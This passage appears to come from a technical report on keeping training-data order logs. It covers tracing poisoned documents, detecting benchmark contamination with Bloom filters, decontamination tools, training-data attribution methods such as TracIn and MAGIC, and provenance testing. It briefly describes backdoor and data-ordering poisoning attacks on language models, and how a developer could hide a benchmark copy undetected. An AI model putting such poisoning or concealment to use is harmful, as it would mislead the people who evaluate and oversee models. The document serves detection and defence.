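*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a model just by changing the order of clean data. A manifest alone cannot reveal this attack because every hash still matches. A developer who has an order log can compare the order the run used with the shuffle that the seed should have produced.

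### If only the hashes remain

Shan and colleagues' method and the three methods for language models all need the training examples themselves, so a developer that has deleted the data and kept only a manifest can't use any of them. The developer can still check the manifest for a poisoned document that someone else has found and published, much as LAION did with known abuse images. An order log would show when the model trained on that document.

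Investigators can't use hashes to find poison that nobody has identified yet, and the hash of one poisoned document doesn't help them find the rest. In the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, each document had its own opening and its own random tokens, so the 250 documents would have 250 unrelated digests. Investigators who had the text could find them all by searching for the trigger.

If the manifest includes web addresses, the developer can also download the pages again and use the hashes to check which ones are unchanged. An order log makes this more practical because the developer can download only the pages used in a given interval of training. An interval of 1,000 steps in Pythia's run covers about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 million documents of OPEN-1B's average length, which is a manageable number to download. But the developer can recover only pages that are still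 online in their original form, and an attacker who controls the poisoned pages can take them down.

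## Data Portraits and the search for test questions in training data

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are online, so web crawlers collect them. When test questions end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well by remembering the answers, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. Investigators checking for contamination have an easier starting point than those tracing poison, because they already have the text they are looking for and don't have to work back from a bad output.

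The hash of a whole page can't reveal a test question copied into it, so *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes that developers publish a record that anyone can use to check whether a given text was in the training data. A developer could publish the data with a search index, but copyright or secrecy may rule this out, and the indexes the paper lists take up nearly twice as much space as the text. The paper's own record contains no text and is about 3% of the size of the data.

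### How a Bloom filter works

The record is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. Here is an invented example with ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions:

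| Action | String | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | red | 1, 6 | bits 1 and 6 become 1 |
| Add | blue | 3, 6 | bit 3 becomes 1, and bit 6 already is |
| Look up | blue | 3, 6 | both are 1, so probably present |
| Look up | green | 3, 8 | bit 8 is 0, so certainly absent |
| Look up | pink | 1, 3 | both are 1, so the filter wrongly reports a match |

The filter never misses a string that someone added, because nothing turns a bit back to 0. It can report a false match, as with "pink", when other strings have set the same bits. Three of the ten bits are 1, so a string that nobody added has a 30% chance of landing on a 1 with each function, and a 9% chance with both.

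For n strings, m bits and k hash functions, the standard approximation is:

```
false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−k × n / m))^k
```

The term e^(−k × n / m) is the expected share of bits that are still 0. With 14.4 bits per string and ten hash functions, half the bits are 0, and the false positive rate is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Marone and Van Durme chose this rate for their filter of the Pile, the text collection that Pythia trained on. The filter takes up 27 gigabytes, and reducing the rate to 0.01% would increase its size to 36 gigabytes.

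### Fitting the Pile into 27 gigabytes

The program cuts each document into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and adds each piece to the filter. To look up a passage, it checks every run of 50 characters, moving along one character at a time. With pieces of four characters, it would store ABCDEFGHIJKL as ABCD, EFGH and IJKL. To look up CDEFGHI, it would check CDEF, DEFG, EFGH and FGHI, and EFGH would match. Looking up CDEF alone would find no match, even though the original text contains it.

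With 50-character pieces, any passage of at least 99 characters must contain a whole piece, so the filter will always detect an exact copy. A shorter passage may cross a boundary between pieces without containing a whole one. A 60-character question contains a whole piece only 22% of the time, so the filter is unreliable for very short test questions.

The record stays small because it leaves out the overlapping runs. The filter holds about 15 billion pieces. Adding every overlapping run would multiply that number by up to 50 and could make the filter larger than the Pile. A plain list of 32-byte digests for the 15 billion pieces would take up 480 gigabytes.

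A single match is weak evidence because a 1,000-character passage contains 951 runs of 50 characters, which will produce about one false match on average at a false-match rate of 0.1%. The program therefore looks for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart. The chance that two false matches form a chain at any given place is about one in a million. When Marone and Van Durme looked up newspaper articles published after the Pile came out, they found isolated matches but no chains.

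*Data Portraits* also reports checking 136,000 items from summarisation and language test sets in 16.5 seconds, and finding that the Pile contained a whole document from a 2020 English-to-Inuktitut translation test. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a code-writing model, describes a similar 26-gigabyte filter built from the model's training data. Programmers can use it to check whether the model's suggestions copy existing code.

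For today's larger collections, the filter is still much smaller than the text, but it takes up far more space than other records. If a token averages four characters, a filter for Olmo 3's pretraining data would take up about 850 gigabytes, seven times as much as a list of digests for its documents.

Because the filter stores separate pieces, someone who knows one piece of a secret document would have to guess the next 50 characters to find another. But like a MinHash fingerprint, the filter lets anyone test whether the training data includes a collection they already have, and the developer may regard the answer as a trade secret.

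### What matching misses and wrongly flags

A translated question shares almost no 50-character strings with the original, and a thorough rewording shares few. Even small format changes, such as adding a letter before each answer, can break up a chain of matches.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data. They searched all the data from its later instruction training and 1% of the pretraining data for texts similar in meaning to the test questions, and had a language model judge the closest pairs. They found equivalents of every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming contest site Codeforces. They then ran published decontamination methods on these pairs. Olmo 3's own method removed 5.83%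 of the Codeforces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will include, and a model that has learned to do this has a real skill. The fine-tuning experiments are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten murder mysteries from a reasoning test. They rewrote only half of the test's mysteries, four times each. After ten passes over this data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models trained without the mysteries, though for Olmo 3 part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse. The models had apparently become better at this particular test but showed little sign of improvement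 on a related one.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) got a different result with pretraining in *Hubble*. They put paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, into a model's pretraining data, and the model still failed the original questions. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, models trained on questions in one format did worse on the same questions in another format than on questions that were not in their training data. Ten passes of fine-tuning on worked solutions probably teach a model far more about a test than a few paraphrases scattered through billions of tokens.

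Matching also flags harmless text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists common strings that its filter ignores, such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", because many exams use them. Other matches come from sources that the test quotes. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports long matches for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Many of these matched only the passage, which is the same whichever answer is correct. The paper also reports a web page containing a science question about building an icehouse and all four possible answers, but such a match doesn't show that the page identifies the correct one.

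### How an open developer removes test questions

According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), most developers look for runs of words that appear in both the training data and a benchmark, because the method is simple and works on very large collections. Ettinger and colleagues describe decon, the tool that Ai2 built for Olmo 3. To keep the search fast, decon first checks only short runs of words sampled at regular intervals in each document. When one matches a benchmark, it counts how many neighbouring runs on both sides also match, and removes the document if the count is high enough.

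The first version of the tool missed questions from SQuAD, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error. It also mishandled DROP, which asks short questions about long passages. Ai2 then changed the tool to match questions, answers and passages separately, relying mainly on the questions. For multiple-choice tests, the tool now compares the full text of the answers, not just their letters.

Ai2 used decon on the data for midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining, and for the stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Ai2 did not focus on the much larger pretraining collection, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training.

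Another developer has since used the same tool on about 62 million documents. *FLUX* (2026) reports that the tool flagged 243 of them, or about one in 255,000, which together matched 517 test questions. Removing such matches may not change a model's scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes retraining a 7-billion-parameter model without the text that matched two benchmarks, and the retrained model did no worse on either.

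Ai2 still missed a large leak in a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's data for this stage. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the increase. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

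### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Contamination was also one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real fault in a public software project. Developers commonly reported these scores when they released a model. OpenAI announced its decision in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and urged other developers to stop too.

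OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how many tasks leaked or how much the leaks raised the scores. Searching each developer's training data could have shown how many tasks it contained as exact copies.

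The benchmark had a second fault. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. The two faults made each other worse because some tests required a function or setting that the task description never mentioned. A model that had memorized the original fix therefore had an advantage over one that had to solve the problem from the description.

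OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. It later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### When and how often the model saw the text

A Bloom filter can show that a question was in the training data, but not how many copies there were, because adding the same string again doesn't change the filter. It also can't show when the model trained on the question. An order log shows both, and both make a large difference to the model's test score.

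Bordt and colleagues measured this by training models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text, to which they had added questions from seven benchmarks. They put in 4 to 144 copies of each question at random positions and kept 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. The table shows accuracy when each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla" after the model that made it a common guideline:

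| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

More training data weakened the effect. When the smallest model was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, 12 copies raised its accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

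They then tested the effect of timing by adding the questions only between the first and second Chinchilla amounts, about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into the run. After another 2.5 billion tokens, accuracy was still higher on every group of added questions. After five times as much further training, they found no difference. Forgetting depended on new text and stalled when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found forgetting, but 144 copies still had a detectable effect after the same amount of further training, so "completely forgotten" is probably too strong for text that a model has seen that often.

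The results were similar for a larger model. Bordt and colleagues trained a checkpoint of OLMo-7B, an early Ai2 model, on four copies of every question from four benchmarks, and its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then trained it on ordinary data for 25,000 more steps, which was 13% of the remaining training. By the end of those steps, the gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

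Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay is λ, each later step multiplies the direct contribution of an earlier update by (1 − γλ). With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only about 5% of the contribution is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this calculation implies. The researchers used the calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its run, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%, but they did not test either estimate directly. Anyone with an order log and the learning rate schedule can do the same calculation for a particular test question.

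These experiments used only exact copies of benchmark questions, and forgetting may work differently for unusual text such as passwords. Wei and colleagues covered more kinds of text with the Hubble models, which have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each standard model, they trained a counterpart on the same data plus book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to add, from none to 256, so differences between texts can't explain the results. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the added texts. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset.

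Six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, received the added texts only during one half or one quarter of the run. The model trained on them in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while the one trained on them in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. This agrees with the fading memorisation in the Pythia models. Total training data also mattered, since the 8-billion-parameter model memorised most texts less well when it trained on 500 billion tokens. Early, rare exposure can still do harm in a short run, since a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

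The two studies differ on which timing is worst. In Bordt and colleagues' runs, questions had a larger effect when their copies were spread evenly than when most fell near the end. But the copies were placed at random, so, unlike in the Hubble experiment, few questions would have had all their copies late in the run. Both results support Ai2's decision to concentrate on the later stages. They also make the ZebraLogic leak more serious, because it happened in the last stage, when the model had little time left to forget.

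A developer who doesn't want to publish an order log could build a separate filter for each tenth of the run. Together, the ten filters would be about the same size as one filter for the whole run, plus extra space for text that appears in more than one tenth. They would show roughly when the model was trained on a question, but the chance of a false match in at least one filter would be about 1%, up from 0.1% with a single filter.

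### Can anyone trust a developer's own check?

Marone and Van Durme suggest that even a developer with secret training data could publish a Bloom filter of it. The filter never misses a string that was added, but the developer decides what to add and can leave out an embarrassing file. Nobody could detect the omission from the filter alone. If the developer keeps the filter private and announces only that it found no test questions, outsiders have even less evidence.

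Outsiders can catch some omissions by testing the model. If it reproduces a long passage word for word and the filter has no match for it, the filter is probably incomplete. This works only for text that the model was trained on many times. Wei and colleagues tried four standard methods for telling from the model alone whether a text was in its training data. For texts that the largest Hubble model was trained on once, the best method ranked them above texts it wasn't trained on only 54.5% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For texts it was trained on 256 times, at least one method was always right. A developer could therefore hide a single copy of a benchmark with little risk that such tests would expose it.

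A published filter is still more useful than a developer's assurance. The owner of a secret benchmark can download the filter and check it for the questions without sending them to the developer, who might otherwise train on them.

Honest mistakes are also a reason to let outsiders check. Ai2 did not appear to want to hide the ZebraLogic puzzles in its training data, and other people found them because it had published the data. A closed developer could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since this would punish Ai2 for its openness. A closed developer's claim to have clean data deserves less confidence than the same claim from Ai2, even though test questions are known to have leaked into Ai2's data.

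## Attributing a model's behaviour to training examples

Someone who wants to know why a model wrote a particular sentence can use a text search to find training documents with similar wording, without needing the model's weights or an order log. They can also look for the training examples that caused the sentence, meaning the model would have written something else without them. This takes far more computation, and the most accurate methods depend on when the model trained on each example.

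### Finding text that resembles an output

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how Ai2's tool of that name searches a model's entire training data while the user waits. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The speed comes from a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

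```
cat sat on the mat
mat
on the mat
sat on the mat
the cat sat on the mat
the mat
```

Suppose the model writes "sat on the sofa". In this list, the phrase would fall between "sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mat". The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of these two neighbours, so one lookup shows that the longest match is "sat on the". Each comparison halves the part of the list still to search, so a lookup among trillions of positions takes only about 40 comparisons. The tool then works as follows:

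1. Starting from each token of the response, it finds the longest passage that also appears in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain rare words. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23.
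3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response, measured on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens. The machine had no graphics processor but had 40 terabytes of solid-state disk for the index. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

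Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence supporting it. OLMoTrace compares only text, so it would highlight the same passages even if a person had written the response. In one example, the model correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10, and the same calculation appears in its fine-tuning data. The model may have memorised that line or learned from thousands of others how to do the calculation, and the match is consistent with both.

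A search for exact wording can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so on snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source.

### Adding up the steps

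One way to give an example credit for an output is to add up how much the model improved on that output at the steps that used the example. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this idea into a formula called TracIn. For a training example z and an output q, it is:

```
TracIn(z, q) = sum over every step t whose batch contained z:
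    (learning rate / batch size) × (gradient of z) · (gradient of q)
```

A gradient shows how the loss on a text changes as each weight changes, and both gradients use the weights just before step t. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The total is positive if the update that helped the model predict z also helped it predict q.

In an invented run of three steps, the model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0. Each example's loss is half the squared distance between w and the example's target, so its gradient is w minus the target. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per batch, each step moves w halfway to the target. The training examples A, B and C have targets of 8, 4 and 6, and the output has a target of 10.

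| Step | Order A, B, C | Score | Order B, C, A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, with w = 0 | 0.5 × (−8) × (−10) = 40 | B, with w = 0 | 0.5 × (−4) × (−10) = 20 |
| 2 | B, with w = 4 | 0.5 × 0 × (−6) = 0 | C, with w = 2 | 0.5 × (−4) × (−8) = 16 |
| 3 | C, with w = 4 | 0.5 × (−2) × (−6) = 6 | A, with w = 4 | 0.5 × (−4) × (−6) = 12 |
| End | w = 5 | | w = 6 | |

Moving A from the first step to the last cuts its score from 40 to 12 and raises B's from 0 to 20, although the data and the starting weight are the same. Computing the exact sum for an example therefore requires both an order log, to find the steps that used it, and the weights at those steps.

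The scores in the first order add up to 46, but the loss on the output falls by only 37.5, from 50 to 12.5. The formula overshoots because it is accurate only for very small steps, and these are large. In a real digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes at each step.

Calculating the exact sum requires replaying the run, which Pruthi and colleagues considered impractical. They instead compute the product at a few saved checkpoints and assume that the model trained on every example once between consecutive checkpoints. To test whether this method could find mislabelled images, they mislabelled 10% of the images in a training set. More than 80% of those images were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two other methods.

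The shortcut ignores the order of the data. Pruthi and colleagues call this an improvement "in a sense", because another run would use a different order. That is reasonable for judging a dataset in general, but a language model may train on a document only once, and the shortcut would also credit that document at checkpoints from long before or after. A developer with an order log can use just the checkpoint nearest to the step that trained on the document. In most of a Pythia run, that checkpoint is at most 500 steps away.

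### What would happen without the example

Removing an example with a high TracIn score may change the output only a little. In the invented run, skipping A's step leaves w at 4 in either order, with a loss of 18 on the output. The full run ends with a loss of 12.5 when A comes first and 8 when A comes last, so removing A raises the loss by 5.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. A's TracIn score is higher when A comes first, but removing it then has less effect because B and C overwrite most of what A changed.

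Methods based on unrolling account for this by following the effect of an example through every later step:

```
effect of removing z from step t ≈
    (learning rate at t) × (gradient of z at t)
    × (1 − learning rate × curvature), once for each later step
    × (gradient of q at the end of the run)
```

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. It is 1 in this run, so each later step halves A's effect. When A comes first, the estimate is 0.5 × (−8) × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−5) = 5. When A comes last, the estimate is 0.5 × (−4) × (−4) = 8. The true values are 5.5 and 10, so the estimates are a little low but rank the two cases correctly.

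In a real model, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight, and it changes at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had only 300,000 parameters.

Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It requires the segment in which each example was used, but not the exact step, so a rough order log would be enough. To test it, they retrained models many times without random parts of the data and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the changes in exactly the right order and about 0 if its ranking is random.

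On models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the changes better than TracIn's shortcut and influence functions on almost every task. Its advantage was larger when training had stopped early or had used one dataset after another, both common with language models. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much compute as influence functions.

### Scoring examples by when the model saw them

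*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps track of the exact step at which the model trained on each example and simplifies the curvature instead. The method saves a compressed gradient for each example during training, then works backwards from the last step. Each example's score vector, or data value embedding, starts as its gradient times the learning rate. The method then subtracts a share of every later example's vector, with a larger share when the two gradients are more similar. A page about quantum computing therefore loses influence if the model later trains on many similar pages. To score the examples for a new output, a researcher only has to multiply their vectors by the output's gradient.

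Wang and colleagues checked the method on a small digit classifier by leaving out one example at a time and retraining with the same batch order. The scores correlated strongly with the actual effects, whether they removed the example from the whole run or only from the last pass. They also applied the method to a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, but did not repeat the retraining check. On one graphics processor, the method computed vectors for 668 examples a second, compared with 42 for an efficient version of influence functions. Both methods needed about 170 gigabytes of storage.

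In this Pythia run, examples from a brief period at the start had a large effect on the final model, those from the long middle had little, and influence rose again towards the end. Lesci and colleagues found that Pythia models retained little memory of early examples, but they measured how well a model remembers an example, while Wang and colleagues measured the example's effect on other text. Wang and colleagues also divided the scores by the learning rate, which raises the scores of examples seen when the rate is small, as it is during the initial warm-up.

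The method assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the update to each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected the calculation for AdamW. They ranked examples by the effect of removing each from a single step, and compared the ranking with actual retraining. The ranges below cover three learning rates for each model:

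| Model | Assuming plain gradient descent | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The lowest learning rate gave the best result for both models. On small image classifiers, the estimates were also better for examples used near the end of training, because errors build up as the calculation follows an effect through more steps. Deng and colleagues found that hardware noise contributed relatively little error. They also note that replaying the training log is enough to match the batches and the learning rate schedule, so a developer with a good log avoids errors from mismatches in either.

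### Differentiating through a replayed run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid approximating the curvature. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the same data always produces the same model. They then imagine a dial on each training example, set to 1, that controls how much the example counts. MAGIC calculates how the loss on one output would respond to a small turn of every dial:

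1. Compute the output's gradient at the final weights.
2. Go back one step, and load the weights and batch from that step.
3. Calculate how much each example in the batch affected the output through that update.
4. Carry the gradient back through the update, and repeat from step 2 until the start of the run.

Storing the weights from every step would take too much space, so MAGIC uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which saves a small number of training states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. Each rerun has to use the original batches, so MAGIC can't work without the data order.

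One backward pass scores every training example's influence on one output. In practice, it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For a large language model, a developer would have to pay several times the cost of the training run to explain one output.

The accuracy is excellent in some settings and poor in others. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the image test and added a language model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, using an open-source version of MAGIC that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, had released. All three studies compared the predictions with retraining:

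| Model and training | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, whole run | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Image classifier, whole run | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuning | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| 152 million parameters, 100 steps of pretraining | 0.86 to 0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| 86 million parameters, all 30,518 steps of pretraining | 0.17 to 0.22 | Lee and colleagues |

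In the full pretraining run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by about half a percent per step, until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores within range, but they were inaccurate. MAGIC is therefore reliable for fine-tuning and short stretches of pretraining, but these results don't show that it is reliable over a whole pretraining run. Scores from a simple gradient product at one checkpoint, similar to TracIn's shortcut, had almost no correlation with the results of retraining, even over short stretches.

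Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction. In the invented run, MAGIC, like the unrolling formula, would return 5 and 8, but the true effects are 5.5 and 10. The error grows as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' image test, the correlation fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. They also scored 500 language-model outputs with only 50 backward passes to reduce computation, but the correlation fell from 0.995 to 0.39.

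MAGIC also requires a training recipe in which small changes to the data have predictable effects, and many standard recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest starting the calculation a few hundred steps into the run, but this leaves out the earliest examples.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the scores from one run apply to another by scoring the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09. A developer who has lost the data order therefore can't train a similar model and assume that the same examples mattered in the original.

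Results were more consistent for whole categories of data. Worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples from a stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. The test used the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed the examples partly to learn that format.

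### Influence functions and the case for ignoring order

Influence functions need only the finished model and its training data. They estimate how the best weights for the whole dataset would shift if one example counted slightly less:

```
influence(z, q) = (gradient of q) · (inverse of the curvature) · (gradient of z)
```

All three terms use the final weights, so two copies of a document get the same score even if the model trained on one at the start of the run and the other at the end.

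Influence functions ignore the order of the training data, which is appropriate when order makes no difference. A simple statistical model such as a linear regression has one best set of weights, and training reaches it whatever the order of the data. Influence functions predict the effect of removing data from such models almost perfectly. They are also useful when a developer kept no log, and the curvature needs to be calculated only once for any number of outputs. Even when order matters, a developer choosing data for the next model may prefer an average over many possible orders. Bae and colleagues found that averaging the scores from ten models, each trained with different random choices, made influence functions considerably more accurate.

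Language models fit the assumptions of influence functions badly because developers usually stop training before the weights settle, and often train in stages on different data. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma 2B, influence functions did no better than guessing. The test concerned one particular run, which favoured MAGIC, but an investigation of a deployed model also concerns one particular run.

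Influence functions have nevertheless been applied to much larger models than the other methods. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), from Anthropic, used them on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, whereas MAGIC's largest test was on Gemma 2B. The 52-billion-parameter model appears to have remained the largest for some time, since *TiKMiX* (2025) still cites this work as the breakthrough. *TiKMiX* also says that scoring individual examples takes too much computation for large-scale pretraining, and scores whole groups of data instead.

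The Anthropic researchers compared their scores with a quantity that approximates how the finished model would change if someone adjusted its fit to one example while keeping its other predictions about the same. They did not test the scores by retraining models without the examples. The 52-billion-parameter result therefore shows that the calculation is feasible at that size, but not that it identifies the examples that caused an output.

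A high score can also be misleading. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example may score highly because it resembles the output in some way other than the one under study. For example, a researcher looking for the source of a grammatical construction might find sentences on the same topic. When Wang and colleagues used influence functions to rank training texts by their effect on a GPT-2 model's predictions for a passage about a military video game, an unrelated text about popular music came second. They suspect that influence functions are biased towards examples with large gradients. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) rescales the scores to keep such examples from dominating.

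### When part of the record is missing

A developer with an order log but no checkpoints can tell whether and when the model trained on an example, but not how much the example affected its behaviour, because the weights from that step are gone. The developer can still use the log to correct the results of other methods. For example, influence functions will score any text, including the roughly 37 million documents in OPEN-1B's collection that the model never trained on, and a developer with the log can discard those scores. If the developer also kept the starting weights, the code and the data, it could recreate the checkpoints, but only by repeating the run.

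With checkpoints and a log, the developer can replay a short stretch of training and apply MAGIC to it. This could help investigators who have already traced a backdoor to an interval between two checkpoints, though Lee and colleagues tested such stretches only on models with up to 152 million parameters. For Olmo 3 7B, 100 steps use 51,200 examples, whose numbers take up about 205 kilobytes in the index file and whose tokens take up 1.7 gigabytes.

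Like the methods for tracing poison, none of these methods works on hashes, because computing a gradient and searching with OLMoTrace both require the text. A developer that must delete its data could first save Wang and colleagues' vectors and still use them to score each example number for any future output. For 1% of the Pile, those vectors took up about 13 times as much space as the tokens would at four bytes each. Without the text, nobody could read a high-scoring example to see what the model had learned from it.

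## Using data order to show where a model came from

An order log can also help a developer recognise its model in someone else's product. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under a licence with conditions, and later suspects that a competitor's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy. The competitor keeps its weights private, so the developer can only send prompts and study the replies.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which older writing still shows faintly under the new. Similarly, text from late in training usually leaves a stronger trace in a language model than text from early on. A copy of the company's model should therefore predict the company's late training examples slightly better than its early ones. A separately trained model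 should not show this pattern, even if it trained on the same text, because only the company's random shuffle decided which examples came late.

The order test requires no change to the model and still works if the developer publishes the order. A developer could instead train the model to repeat a secret string, but must do this before release. The developer could also check whether the suspect model does better on the training data than on similar held-back text, but this works only while that text stays secret, since a copier could train on it.

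### How the test works

1. Draw a random sample of training examples from the order log.
2. Measure the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives to each one.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood from a reference model that is known to be unrelated.
4. Rank the examples by the result, and compare this ranking with the training order using Spearman's rank correlation.
5. Calculate how often a random order would match at least as well. This is the p-value.

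For n examples, the correlation is:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here is an invented example with five documents, where rank 1 is the lowest score:

| Document | Place in training | Suspect | Reference | Difference | Rank by suspect alone | Rank by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −210 | −212 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −340 | −341 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
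| C | 3 | −180 | −184 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | −290 | −293 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 5 | −250 | −256 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's scores alone give squared rank differences of 9, 1, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. Some documents are much easier to predict than others, and this variation hides a data order effect of a few points. Subtracting the reference scores removes most of the variation, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ rises to 0.8.

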